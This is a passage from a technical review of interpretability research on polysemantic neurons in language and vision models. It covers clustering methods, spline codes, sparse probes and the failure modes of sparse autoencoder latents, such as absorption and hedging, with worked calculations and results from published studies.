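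Revising the descriptions raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 on neurons from four layers each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. In the fifth layer of Qwen, it rose from 0.49 to 0.59. The main comparison was with the same system without revisions, so the gain is evidence for revising descriptions rather than for having several of them. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama but only two or three in the other models. The difference may be real, or the number may depend on how finely the language model divides its first draft.

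These descriptions are useful for step 2 because they name competing features. However, they do not identify the activity inside the network that would show which description fits a new input, so someone has to read the input to decide.

### The pattern of many neurons

An older approach interprets neurons together rather than one at a time. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the reason with a code like those described earlier. Suppose two neurons are active. If one responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and the other to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels, the meaning they share is the car wheel.

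Black and colleagues extend this to all the neurons in one or more layers. Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, and the full list of these states is a "spline code". Inputs with the same code lie in one region, called a polytope, where the network applies a single linear transformation. Inputs whose codes differ in only a few neurons usually undergo similar transformations. Black and colleagues expected such inputs to have similar meanings.

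When words and word pieces in GPT-2 Small were clustered by the number of neurons whose states differed between their codes, the clusters were meaningful, even though the codes omit the size of each activation. An early layer grouped "http" with "https", and a later one grouped different terms for patients in medical trials. In an image classifier, region boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. A third prediction, that dense boundaries mark where scaling an activation changes its meaning, held only in part.

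The number of possible codes doubles with each neuron, so 20 neurons allow about a million. Two features active together may also produce a code unlike the code for either feature alone. Black and colleagues acknowledge that the approach does not yet break a network into features that people can understand independently. They also found that many directions in the two models had a single meaning across regions, which suggests that a linear description would often be enough.

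### Clusters and named features

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron embeddings, by Foote | Inputs, lower-layer activations and the neuron's weights | Unnamed clusters of inputs |
| PURE, by Dreyer and colleagues | Inputs, lower-layer activations and gradients | Unnamed clusters and the nearest one for a new input |
| Channel splitting, by Hesse and colleagues | The same, plus class labels | A channel for each of two classes and a remainder |
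| DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues | Inputs, lower-layer activations and weights | Unnamed subunits that add up to the neuron |
| PRISM, by Kopf and colleagues | Texts, an embedding model and a language model | Five descriptions per neuron |
| NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues | Texts, an embedding model and a language model | A varying number of descriptions per neuron |
| Spline codes, by Black and colleagues | The on-off states of many neurons | Unnamed clusters of inputs |

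None of these methods returns a named disambiguating feature. The methods based on contributions come closest, because the centre of each cluster shows which lower-layer units drove the neuron. A unit that contributes strongly to one cluster and hardly at all to another is a good candidate, but this unit is usually another neuron, which may also be polysemantic. Applying the same calculation to the latents of a sparse autoencoder for the lower layer would give candidates that are easier to name, if the latents are accurate.

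Foote suggests a different extension, measuring which clusters from different neurons are active together, but leaves it to future work. If the car-front cluster of one neuron were usually active with the wheel cluster of another, each could help decode the other, even though both neurons are polysemantic. This would apply step 3 to clusters instead of latents.

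## What have studies of language models found?

One layer of a small language model had neurons that were ambiguous individually but together identified a phrase. Later studies found single neurons that track context, and sparse-autoencoder latents whose meaning depends on which other latents are active.

### Phrases spread across several neurons

A language model receives "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something different from its separate words. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used 21 such phrases to look for neurons that respond to a word combination but not to either word in other contexts. The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Its main tool was a sparse probe, a linear classifier that uses at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the neuron that best predicts a feature.

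For each phrase, many single neurons separated it almost perfectly from near misses such as "social" followed by another word. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated word combinations. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Its strongest examples would have misled an analyst, because 16 of the top 20 in a sample of 10 billion tokens were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

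Three neurons from one layer all responded to "social security", and some unrelated inputs activated them more strongly. But adding their three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other token combination observed. Suppose the phrase gives each neuron an activation of 2, and each unrelated input activates only one of the three, by up to 5. No single neuron reliably identifies the phrase, but the phrase's total is 6 and an unrelated input's is at most 5. If an unrelated input activated one neuron by 7, its total would exceed the phrase's, but a rule requiring all three neurons to be active would still exclude it.

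Two-word phrases suit this kind of code because only one can end at a given token. The sum is something analysts compute to read the code, and the evidence that the models themselves use such codes is indirect. An idealised version of the scheme needs large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless several inputs raise its activation together. The Pythia models had this pattern of weights and biases mainly in the first quarter of their layers.

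A probe may need several neurons even when none of them is polysemantic. The same study found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person was alive. A probe for living female footballers might need both of these and a neuron for football, even if each had only one meaning. For the phrases, the wider text sample ruled out this explanation by showing that the neurons also responded to unrelated text.

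### One neuron, four kinds of text

The other early result comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. The team trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations, and used one with 4,096 latents for the main analysis.

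Each latent computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ),

where x lists the activations of all 512 neurons, eᵢ holds the latent's weights, and b and cᵢ are biases. Suppose the four-topic neuron has an activation of 0.8 on both a Korean sentence and a citation. A latent for Korean text can still be active on the first and silent on the second, because it also reads the other 511 neurons. It can have positive weights from neurons that Korean text activates and negative weights from those that citations activate. When the autoencoder reconstructs the layer, most of the 0.8 then comes from the Korean latent in one case and from a citation latent in the other.

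This is the same principle as reading a feature's code, except that training sets the weights. The evidence that distinguishes Korean from citations is spread over many neurons, so the autoencoder doesn't provide a single feature that an analyst could name and use to tell them apart.

512 numbers can determine 4,096 unknown values only if few of those values are nonzero, and even then the exact calculation can be very hard. Bricken and colleagues worried that stronger algorithms might recover features that the language model could not access. They chose a sparse autoencoder partly because its encoder resembles a layer of the model and should have similar decoding power. This makes it more plausible that the model could read the same features, but doesn't show that it does.

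"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an attempt to prevent polysemantic neurons by training models in which few neurons, or only one, could be active at a time. The neurons remained polysemantic. The paper explains this with an example in which four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If it fires only on A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on A and B, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to both features.

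A second neuron that fired on A and C would make it possible to tell all four apart. Both neurons would be active for A, only the first for B, only the second for C and neither for D, so the loss could approach zero. But a model that allows only one active neuron at a time can't use this code, because A requires both to be active.

### Neurons that track context

The context neurons for French, patents and Go code mentioned earlier may play this disambiguating role. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested their importance by setting one neuron to zero throughout a text. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8 per cent on average. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. Other kinds of text were nearly unaffected. A larger model may spread the same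 information over more neurons, so removing one does less harm.

Some apparent context neurons tracked something else. Neurons that the probes selected for particular types of athlete usually responded to anything about the sport. The neuron for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada. This was presumably a good cue for hockey players among the names in the probe's dataset, but it would fail on a Canadian politician.

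Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, explains how neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small can obtain such information. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Six heads in this layer spread their attention widely over the preceding text and depend only weakly on its content. Their combined effect on the input to neuron j is approximately

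Σ posᵢ × contribution(j, xᵢ),

where posᵢ is the attention given to position i, and the contribution is the amount by which the token at that position, xᵢ, pushes neuron j up or down.

One neuron's input rises with tokens such as "favour", "centre" and "BBC", and falls with "favor", "center" and "Texas", so the neuron appears to distinguish Commonwealth from American English. Each word adds a little evidence for one variety or the other, much like the addition of log odds described earlier. But the tokens include place names as well as spellings, so an American article about London would push the neuron towards "Commonwealth".

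Gibson found more than a hundred context-sensitive neurons using the model's weights and a single calibration text, including some that the text did not activate. An analyst could use this method to list candidate context features without searching a large corpus. The approximation holds only for the first layer, and Gibson worked it out with "the" as the current token.

The German-text neuron in Pythia 70M provides better evidence that later parts of a model depend on context. Disabling this neuron raised the loss on German text, especially on selected three-token sequences. Quirke and colleagues tested these sequences by placing each one after 20 random tokens drawn from the 100 most common in German, so the preceding text looked German but had no meaning that could help the model predict the sequence.

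The neuron's direct effect on the output made common German tokens more likely and left the likelihood of common English ones almost unchanged. The model had learned to predict the selected sequences around checkpoint 10, but disabling the neuron had a negligible effect on those predictions before checkpoint 30. The predictions did not improve as the model came to depend on the neuron. The large loss after disabling the neuron therefore measures how much the final model relies on it, not how much that reliance improved the model's predictions.

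Quirke and colleagues also report that the later detectors of German sequences do not correspond to individual neurons. The German neuron therefore does not disambiguate one known polysemantic neuron, although it affects later computations in a similar way to a feature that does.

### Latents that are active together

The most direct study of co-activation in language models examines sparse autoencoder latents, not neurons. As part of a 2024 research programme, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied GPT-2 Small and the larger Gemma 2 2B. Their autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They asked how often two latents are active on the same token, and whether latents that are active together can be understood separately.

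If two latents are active independently, the share of tokens on which both are active should be the product of their individual shares. Two latents that are each active on 1 per cent of tokens should both be active on one token in 10,000, or about 205 tokens in a sample of 2.048 million. In the observed data, many pairs were active together much less often than expected, and some more often.

To find groups of latents, Clarke and colleagues calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. If two latents are each active on 1,000 tokens and overlap on 500, their similarity is 500/1,500, or 0.33. If one latent is active on 100,000 tokens, including all 1,000 on which another is active, their similarity is 0.01. This keeps very common latents from being linked to every other latent.

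They then drew a graph with latents as points and scores as links, and removed weak links until no connected group contained more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up isolated, and a small fraction remained in clusters. The cut-off depends on the data, so an isolated latent is not necessarily independent of all others.

One cluster of latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small closely matches the idea of decoding an ambiguous unit from the units active with it. It has a latent for each day of the week and an eighth linked to all of them. The eighth responds mainly to "Tuesday", so an analyst who looked only at its strongest examples would take it for another Tuesday latent. But when it is active with the Friday latent, the token is "Friday" without a preceding space, which GPT-2 treats as a different token from "Friday" with one. When the Friday latent is active alone, the token is the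 version with a space.

A cluster in Gemma's middle layers responds to the word "of" after an expression of quantity. A latent for "one of" is active in every case, and the other latents change what the combination means.

| Latents active alongside "one of" | Text before "of" |
|---|---|
| "Some of" | "some" |
| "All of" | "all" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "some of" stronger | "many" |
| "Some of" and "all of", with "all of" stronger | "almost all" |
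| "One of" a stated number, and "all of" | "both" or "each" |

In other clusters, latents activate together when the text is ambiguous. Five latents in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small respond to different uses of "how". Clear questions ("how did you guys meet?") mainly activate one of them, and statements of degree ("how difficult this issue is") mainly activate another. Both are active on "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement. A Gemma cluster behaves similarly with possessive apostrophes. It has separate latents for inanimate owners, generic people such as "the sellers", and particular people or groups, although the latent for particular people or groups also fired on "Buyer's Premium" and "Owner's Manuals". Between clear cases, one latent weakens as another strengthens.

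In these clusters, the strongest latent indicates the likely reading. When both latents are active at similar strengths, two readings remain possible, which Clarke and colleagues suggest could help to measure a model's uncertainty. A latent for a question mark or for the next word would be closer to a disambiguating feature than the second latent is.

Co-occurrence became less frequent as the autoencoders grew from 768 to 49,152 latents. This is partly because the number of latents active on a token levelled off at about 30, so doubling the width halves how often a typical latent is active and quarters the rate at which a pair would co-occur by chance. But pairs that co-occurred more often than chance also became less common, and clusters became smaller. A small autoencoder might describe a red circle with one latent for "red" and another for "circle", while a large one has room for a "red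 circle" latent. If so, some clusters reflect the size of the autoencoder rather than how the language model stores the information.

The researchers found the examples by manually looking through clusters for ones that made sense, and Gemma's clusters were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. Some clusters were also incomplete. One contained latents for the number words "two" to "ten" but not "one", possibly because of absorption, in which one latent takes over part of another's role. The main evidence is correlational, so it does not show that either model combines the latents the way an analyst does.

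### One word or two concepts?

A neuron that fires on "bank" in sentences about both lenders and rivers may be polysemantic, or it may have a single feature, the word form "bank". In the second case, another part of the model has to determine the meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how often measurements of overlap confuse these possibilities by comparing pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design.

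| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "Bank" as a lender in both sentences | "Bank" as a lender, then as a riverside |
| **Different words** | Two synonyms | Two unrelated words |

The sentences covered 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings, though only 251 had usable synonyms. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa compared the neuron activations at the target words. If overlap came mainly from shared concepts, activations should overlap more for synonyms than for one word used with two meanings. The opposite was true in all nine models tested, which ranged from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for synonyms.

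They summarised the difference as

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning).

R is positive when word form contributes more overlap than meaning, and 1 when word form accounts for all of it. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. It was already 0.71 in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Most of the word-form signal therefore seems to come from the embeddings, and later layers partly replace it with information about meaning.

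Missing context is unlikely to explain the whole result. GPT-2 uses only the text up to the current word, so if a sentence begins "The bank of the river", it has no evidence of the meaning when it processes "bank". But BERT and ELECTRA use the text on both sides, and their lowest values of R were 0.21 and 0.25, not far below GPT-2's.

The effect also appeared in sparse autoencoders. Ait Hou and Hwa counted a latent as blending two senses of a word if it fired about equally strongly for both. Between 18 and 36 per cent of the latents active for a word did so, depending on the layer and the model. Increasing the number of latents on GPT-2 from 32,000 to 128,000 hardly changed the share, which rose from 18 to 22 per cent in one layer and fell from 29 to 26 per cent in another. In Clarke and colleagues' study, by contrast, extra width made co-occurring clusters rarer.

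A latent that always fires on "bank" may be an accurate detector of that word, so blending senses is not necessarily an error. But the paper's main example responds similarly to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "cell", and fires on 47.5 per cent of all inputs. A latent that fires this often can't identify a particular word. It may track something much broader that is unrelated to either sense, although the paper says that it encodes word form.

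Fewer than 1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons strongly separated the senses of a given word. To test whether the model uses these neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the neurons' activations with averages and measured perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text less well. Replacing the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on the others. Replacing the neurons for the opposite sense raised it by 0.55 on sentences with that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the others. The second result is weak, because replacing random neurons lowered perplexity on the same sentences by 0.64. Replacing neurons that did not separate the senses had little effect on either set of sentences.

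In a test on 20 ambiguous words, a classifier identified the right sense 89.8 per cent of the time using the most selective quarter of neurons in GPT-2. It still reached 83.6 per cent using neurons that were individually poor at separating the senses. This accuracy may be partly due to some senses being much more common than others, but the result also fits the idea that weak cues from many neurons can together identify a meaning.

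How much apparent polysemanticity shared word forms explain depends on whether one counts input pairs or neurons. On inputs containing ambiguous words, about 57 per cent of the input pairs that made a neuron look polysemantic shared a word form. But when the researchers corrected the scores for word form, using what they describe as a conservative correction, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the neurons previously labelled polysemantic in GPT-2 lost that label.

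An analyst listing a neuron's competing features may find two clusters of inputs that contain the same word, such as "bank". The neuron may then be responding to the word and not to either meaning. A finance feature would still show which kind of bank the text is about, but that would not be evidence that the neuron holds two concepts in superposition.

### Neurons in the context of a task

Researchers increasingly interpret neurons by what they do on particular inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost fully, which made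 the circuit as compact as one built from sparse-autoencoder latents.

Earlier researchers had often used the coordinates of the layer's output, after its weights have mixed the neurons together. Circuits in those coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons. In a second task, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps such as linking a city to its state. Changing these neurons changed the answer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), one of several recent efforts to find such groups automatically, also cites evidence of sparse computation through neurons in a much newer model.

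A circuit can be compact even if its neurons are polysemantic. The verb test used short sentences from four templates, so most of a polysemantic neuron's other triggers never appeared. If a neuron responds to plural subjects and to Korean text, only its response to plural subjects matters in these sentences. The task limits which of the neuron's meanings can apply, and the neuron's role may be different in other text.

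The context that makes a neuron fire can lie far from the current word. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and calculated how much each earlier token contributed to their strongest activations. The preceding eight tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. An analyst who labels a neuron in a later layer from short excerpts may therefore miss the words that made it fire.

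ADAG groups neurons that have similar causes and effects on a set of prompts, then has language models describe each group. On the questions about capitals, a person had identified groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The automatic descriptions predicted which input tokens activated the groups about as well as the human ones did, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. The automatic descriptions were better at predicting the groups' effects on the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. The descriptions explain what a neuron does on the chosen prompts, but they don't isolate the other feature that would distinguish this role from the neuron's role on other prompts.

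Unlike ReLU neurons, neurons in many current language models can have negative activations. A neuron's positive and negative activations may have different causes, so the sign can help identify the cause. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) therefore gives each neuron two descriptions, one for each sign, and uses the one that matches the neuron's activation on the current input.

Splitting a neuron's activations by sign still leaves ambiguity within each sign. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared neurons split this way with the latents of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input. At their highest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as the latents. Across the full range of activations, the neurons were noticeably harder to interpret because weaker activations formed several coherent groups.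 Many transcoder latents also closely matched individual neurons, so replacing such a neuron with its matching latent may do little to separate its competing features.

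## Can latents from sparse autoencoders be trusted as disambiguating features?

Analysts who use latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as disambiguating features usually assume that an active latent means its feature is present and an inactive one means it is absent, but training guarantees neither. Errors are most likely for features that often occur together. Useful disambiguating features are therefore prone to these errors, because they must often occur with one of the competing features.

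### Why merging features lowers the loss

A standard SAE reconstructs a layer's activations x as x̂, a sum of latent directions scaled by the latents' activations z₁, z₂ and so on. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps the latents sparse, and λ sets its strength. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest activations for each input.

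Suppose features a and b each have the value 1 when present. The table shows how many latents are active in an SAE with one latent per feature and in an SAE with a third latent for the pair. The frequencies are invented.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, one per feature | Active latents, with a third for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| b only | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 8% | 2 | 1 |
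| Neither | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.12 |

The third latent cuts the average activity by 40 per cent and adds no error. ReLU units can easily compute this arrangement, because ReLU(a − b) is zero when both features are present and ReLU(a + b − 1) is positive only then. The L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations rather than their number, but it is also lower with the third latent. If a and b have perpendicular directions, reconstructing both takes either two activations of 1 or one activation of √2 (about 1.41) along the diagonal between them.

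The latent for b is now active on only two of every ten inputs that contain b, which makes b harder to use as a cue.

A third latent for a and b together also reduces the average number of active latents when the two features are independent, but by less. If each occurs independently on 10 per cent of inputs, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.19. *Broken Latents*, a LessWrong post from December 2024, found such a latent after training an SAE with eight latents on four independent features. Of the four spare latents, two stayed inactive, one duplicated another latent, and one represented a pair of features. When that pair occurred together, only the pair's latent was active.

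The post also tested tied SAEs, which use the same weights to compute the latents and to reconstruct the layer. These learned one correct latent per feature and left the other four latents inactive. A tied SAE can't use ReLU(a − b) as a latent for a without also subtracting b from the reconstruction.

### Composed features in toy data

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether SAEs learn combinations of features instead of individual ones. Every input contained one of two x features and one of two y features, which gave four equally common pairs. A small network stored the features in two dimensions, with x₁ opposite x₂, y₁ opposite y₂, and the two axes at right angles.

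SAEs trained on these two dimensions mostly learned the diagonals, such as "x₁ with y₁". When both features in a pair always had the same strength, only one of five SAEs found even one original feature. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly.

Commenters on the post objected that the SAEs could not identify which features were the original ones. An SAE receives only points in a plane, and the experimenter's axes are one of infinitely many ways to describe that plane. When the two features have equal strengths, every point lies on a diagonal, so the diagonals are arguably the true features, as the post's first author conceded. When the strengths are independent, the points fill a square evenly, but the L1 penalty is still slightly lower for the diagonals. For strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the activations add up to 1 on average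 along the original axes and about 0.94 along the diagonals.

A further test is better evidence of failure because three-quarters of its inputs contained a single feature, so the data did contain information about the original axes. By the same arithmetic, the original features now have the lower penalty (0.63 against 0.77). More of the best SAEs found them, but not reliably, and no training setting consistently helped. Another commenter suspected that such small SAEs get stuck in solutions that are suboptimal even by their own loss.

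Each pair of features was also unusually common in this experiment, because two sets of two features make only four pairs. Two sets of ten make 100, each much rarer than the features in it. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features once pairs became rare enough. The problem would then remain mainly for features that tend to occur together, as a good context feature and its competitor often do.

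### Absorption: when silence misleads

An SAE doesn't need a spare latent to merge features if one of them always accompanies the other. For example, every image of alloy wheels is also an image of wheels. If "wheels" is the parent feature and "alloy wheels" is the child, two latents can divide the work like this:

| Latent | Active when | Direction it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | Wheels are present, but not alloy wheels | Wheels |
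| Alloy wheels | Alloy wheels are present | Wheels + alloy wheels |

The reconstruction is exact, and no image needs more than one of the two latents. An analyst would see wheels in every image that activates the first latent and label it "wheels". But the latent does not activate for a car with alloy wheels, so a rule that treats its inactivity as evidence for a cat face would give the wrong answer for that car.

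Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A Is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They looked for it in a task with known answers, identifying the first letter of a token. Latents that seemed to detect a given letter failed to activate on some tokens that began with it. Changing the number of latents or how many were active did not solve the problem. In a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, they found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

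Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a broad latent such as "maths" is replaced by narrower ones such as "algebra" and "geometry". To distinguish the two, Chanin and colleagues first used sparse probes to find all the main latents for a letter. Adding a second latent clearly improved the probe for "L", which indicated a split, but made little difference for "N".

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) more recently measured full absorption on the same task in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Full absorption occurs when all of a letter's main latents fall below a threshold while another latent carries a substantial part of the letter's representation. The rate was 21.4 per cent for the best standard SAE they trained on GPT-2 Small and 17 per cent for an existing SAE on the larger Mistral-7B.

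Absorption at a similar rate would noticeably weaken the wheels cue. If wheels appear in 90 per cent of car fronts and 10 per cent of cat faces, as in the earlier example, and absorption silences the latent on a fifth of the images with wheels, the latent is active for 72 per cent of car fronts and 8 per cent of cat faces. An active latent is as informative as before, since the ratio is still nine to one. But when the latent is silent, the chance of a car front is now 23 per cent instead of 10, so the average information falls from 0.53 to 0.34 bits.

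### Hedging: when an SAE has too few latents

Wider SAEs are more prone to absorption, but narrow ones are prone to hedging, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso describe in *Feature Hedging* (2025). If a feature has no latent of its own, the latents for correlated features take on part of its direction. Hedging requires correlated features and an SAE with fewer latents than features. The researchers consider both conditions almost certain in language models.

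A small calculation shows why hedging lowers the reconstruction error. Take an SAE with one latent, which is active whenever feature f₁ is present. A second feature, f₂, occurs on 20 per cent of the inputs with f₁ and never without it. Both have the value 1 when present, and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent adds f₁ + wf₂ to the reconstruction, the average squared error in f₂ on inputs with f₁ is

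0.2(1 − w)² + 0.8w².

A pure latent, with w = 0, has an error of 0.20. The lowest error is 0.16, at w = 0.2, so including a little of f₂ helps.

If f₂ also occurs on 10 per cent of inputs without f₁, the constant in the SAE's reconstruction can include 0.1 of f₂, so the best w is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best w would be zero if the features were independent and negative if they occurred together less often than chance.

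*Feature Hedging* tested these frequencies in toy data. In the second case, the SAE hedged with an L1 coefficient of 0.001. A coefficient of 0.1 prevented this because the mixed latent slightly increased the number of active latents. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly. However, according to an update to *Feature hedging: another way correlated features break SAEs*, the post that preceded the paper, a stronger penalty never removes hedging when one feature always accompanies another or when the features are negatively correlated.

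Tied SAEs don't solve this problem either. In one test in *Broken Latents*, a tied SAE had five latents for 20 features. One feature had no latent of its own but occurred whenever either of two features with latents did. Those two latents each came to represent part of it, and both were weakly active when it occurred alone. In another test, an SAE with a single latent mixed a parent feature with its two children. Such mixing could also affect Matryoshka SAEs, which train small subsets of latents to reconstruct the input on their own, partly in the hope of representing parent features cleanly.

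A hedged latent gives false positives. If a wheels latent has taken on part of the direction for roads, a cat on a road could activate it weakly. In the five-latent test, weak and strong activations formed separate peaks, so a threshold would have distinguished them. The post describes an extra loss term that penalised weak activations and removed the mixing in toy data. This was hard to make work on real language models, possibly because the peaks overlap.

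Mixing can also affect how strongly a latent activates. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers behind the earlier study of co-occurring latents gave an example from its days-of-the-week cluster. When a day's latent was active together with the latent linked to all the days, each was only about half as strong as the day's latent was alone. An analyst who used such a latent to subtract a competing feature's contribution could therefore remove only about half of it.

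Widening an SAE worsens absorption but reduces hedging, so no width avoids both problems. The number of latents allowed to be active also matters, and *Sparse but Wrong* argues that researchers should not treat it as a free choice.

### Correlated concepts in language models

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on text in which they controlled how often concepts occurred together. They generated about 383,000 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They varied the correlation between two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, and trained several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

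Supervised probes tracked the concepts much better than the best single latents did. Most methods, including the probes, got worse once the correlation passed 0.5. Most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier needed at least ten of them before its performance levelled off. A single latent may therefore be an incomplete cue for a concept even if it responds only to that concept.

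The researchers also steered the models by setting one latent to five times its highest activation. They used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on the intended concept, and divided this by the summed effects on all the other concepts. For standard ReLU SAEs, this ratio averaged 0.30 on Pythia and 0.25 on Gemma, so the side effects added up to three or four times the intended effect. The most selective latents reached 0.89 and 1.16.

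These averages were the same whether the correlation in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated training data can't explain the side effects. They may come partly from the size of the change, which goes well beyond the activations in normal text. The side effects matter for the intervention test described earlier, in which an analyst changes the cue while holding the shared neuron fixed. If pushing a wheels latent also changes how the network represents roads, a shift towards "car" in later layers doesn't show that the network relies on wheels.

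### Latents that blend several meanings

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes latents that combine different meanings. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one latent responded to "cookies" in both recipes and text about web privacy. In GPT-2 large, another responded to "too" in both "it was too hot" and "me too". These latents may simply detect word forms, a confound discussed earlier. Either way, if a neuron's competing features are food and online tracking, the "cookies" latent can't distinguish them because it accompanies both. An analyst who tested it mostly on recipes might mistake it for a good food cue.

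To reduce blending, Levinson trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the latent directions of the first. The first SAE's loss included a penalty for directions that the second could reconstruct easily. With this penalty, "cookies" split into one latent for food and two for the web, and "too" split into one latent for each meaning. On GPT-2 large, the average correlation between latents' activity fell by 7.5 per cent, and reconstruction error rose by 9.3 per cent.

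The true improvement may be smaller. The average correlation was 0.00227 in the baseline SAE, but about 0.00215 in four other SAEs also trained without the penalty. Compared with those four, the reduction is only about 2 per cent.

Levinson also gave a language model a description of each latent and asked it to distinguish real activating examples from altered ones. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 51.6 per cent of the matched latents improved. The blended latent for "too" scored 0.73, while the two latents that replaced it scored 0.68 and 0.17. A description can therefore score well even when its latent blends two meanings.

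### Where latents do better

Despite these faults, latents can be much better than neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained toy networks to copy 64 features through 8, 16 or 32 ReLU neurons, then trained an SAE with 64 latents on each network. For every feature, they found the neuron and the latent that correlated with it most. At all three sizes, the best latent correlated more strongly with the feature than the best neuron did, on average. This supports using SAEs to undo superposition, but only under favourable conditions, because the features were independent and the SAE had one latent for each.

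A different SAE design can also reduce absorption. Some features appear to need more than one direction. In Mistral-7B, for example, the months form a ring, which a standard SAE covers with many separate latents. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, in an idealised case, the L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a few perpendicular ones can reconstruct the feature exactly. As with composed features, this happens because a point on the diagonal between two directions incurs a smaller penalty when reconstructed with one latent than with two.

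Their subspace-aware SAE replaces single latents with small groups and limits how many groups can be active. On GPT-2 Small, they compared 4,096 groups of six latents, with 20 groups active at a time, to standard SAEs of the same total size.

| Measure | Best standard SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption of first letters | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Accuracy in identifying a category member, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
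| Next-token prediction preserved after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written descriptions | 88.4% | 83.2% |

Reconstruction loses 1.3 per cent of prediction quality, up from 0.3 per cent. The groups are also harder to describe, because each can represent several related things.

Interventions on the groups were fairly selective. In Mistral-7B, removing the month group's component from the layer lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent in prompts that called for one, while removing the weekday group's component lowered it only to 84.7 per cent. A month group could therefore be a useful cue that a text mentions a date, but an analyst would still have to work out what the directions inside it mean.

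### Checks before relying on a latent

Testing a latent across several SAEs is safer than relying on one. An analyst can train SAEs with different widths, sparsity settings and random seeds, find the closest match to the chosen latent in each, and recalculate how well that match separates the competing features when the shared neuron is active. Some latents may have no match, since Longon and colleagues list inconsistency among the known limitations of SAEs. Absorption may be the cause if the matching latents miss more cases in wider SAEs, and hedging may be the cause if they give more false alarms in narrower ones.

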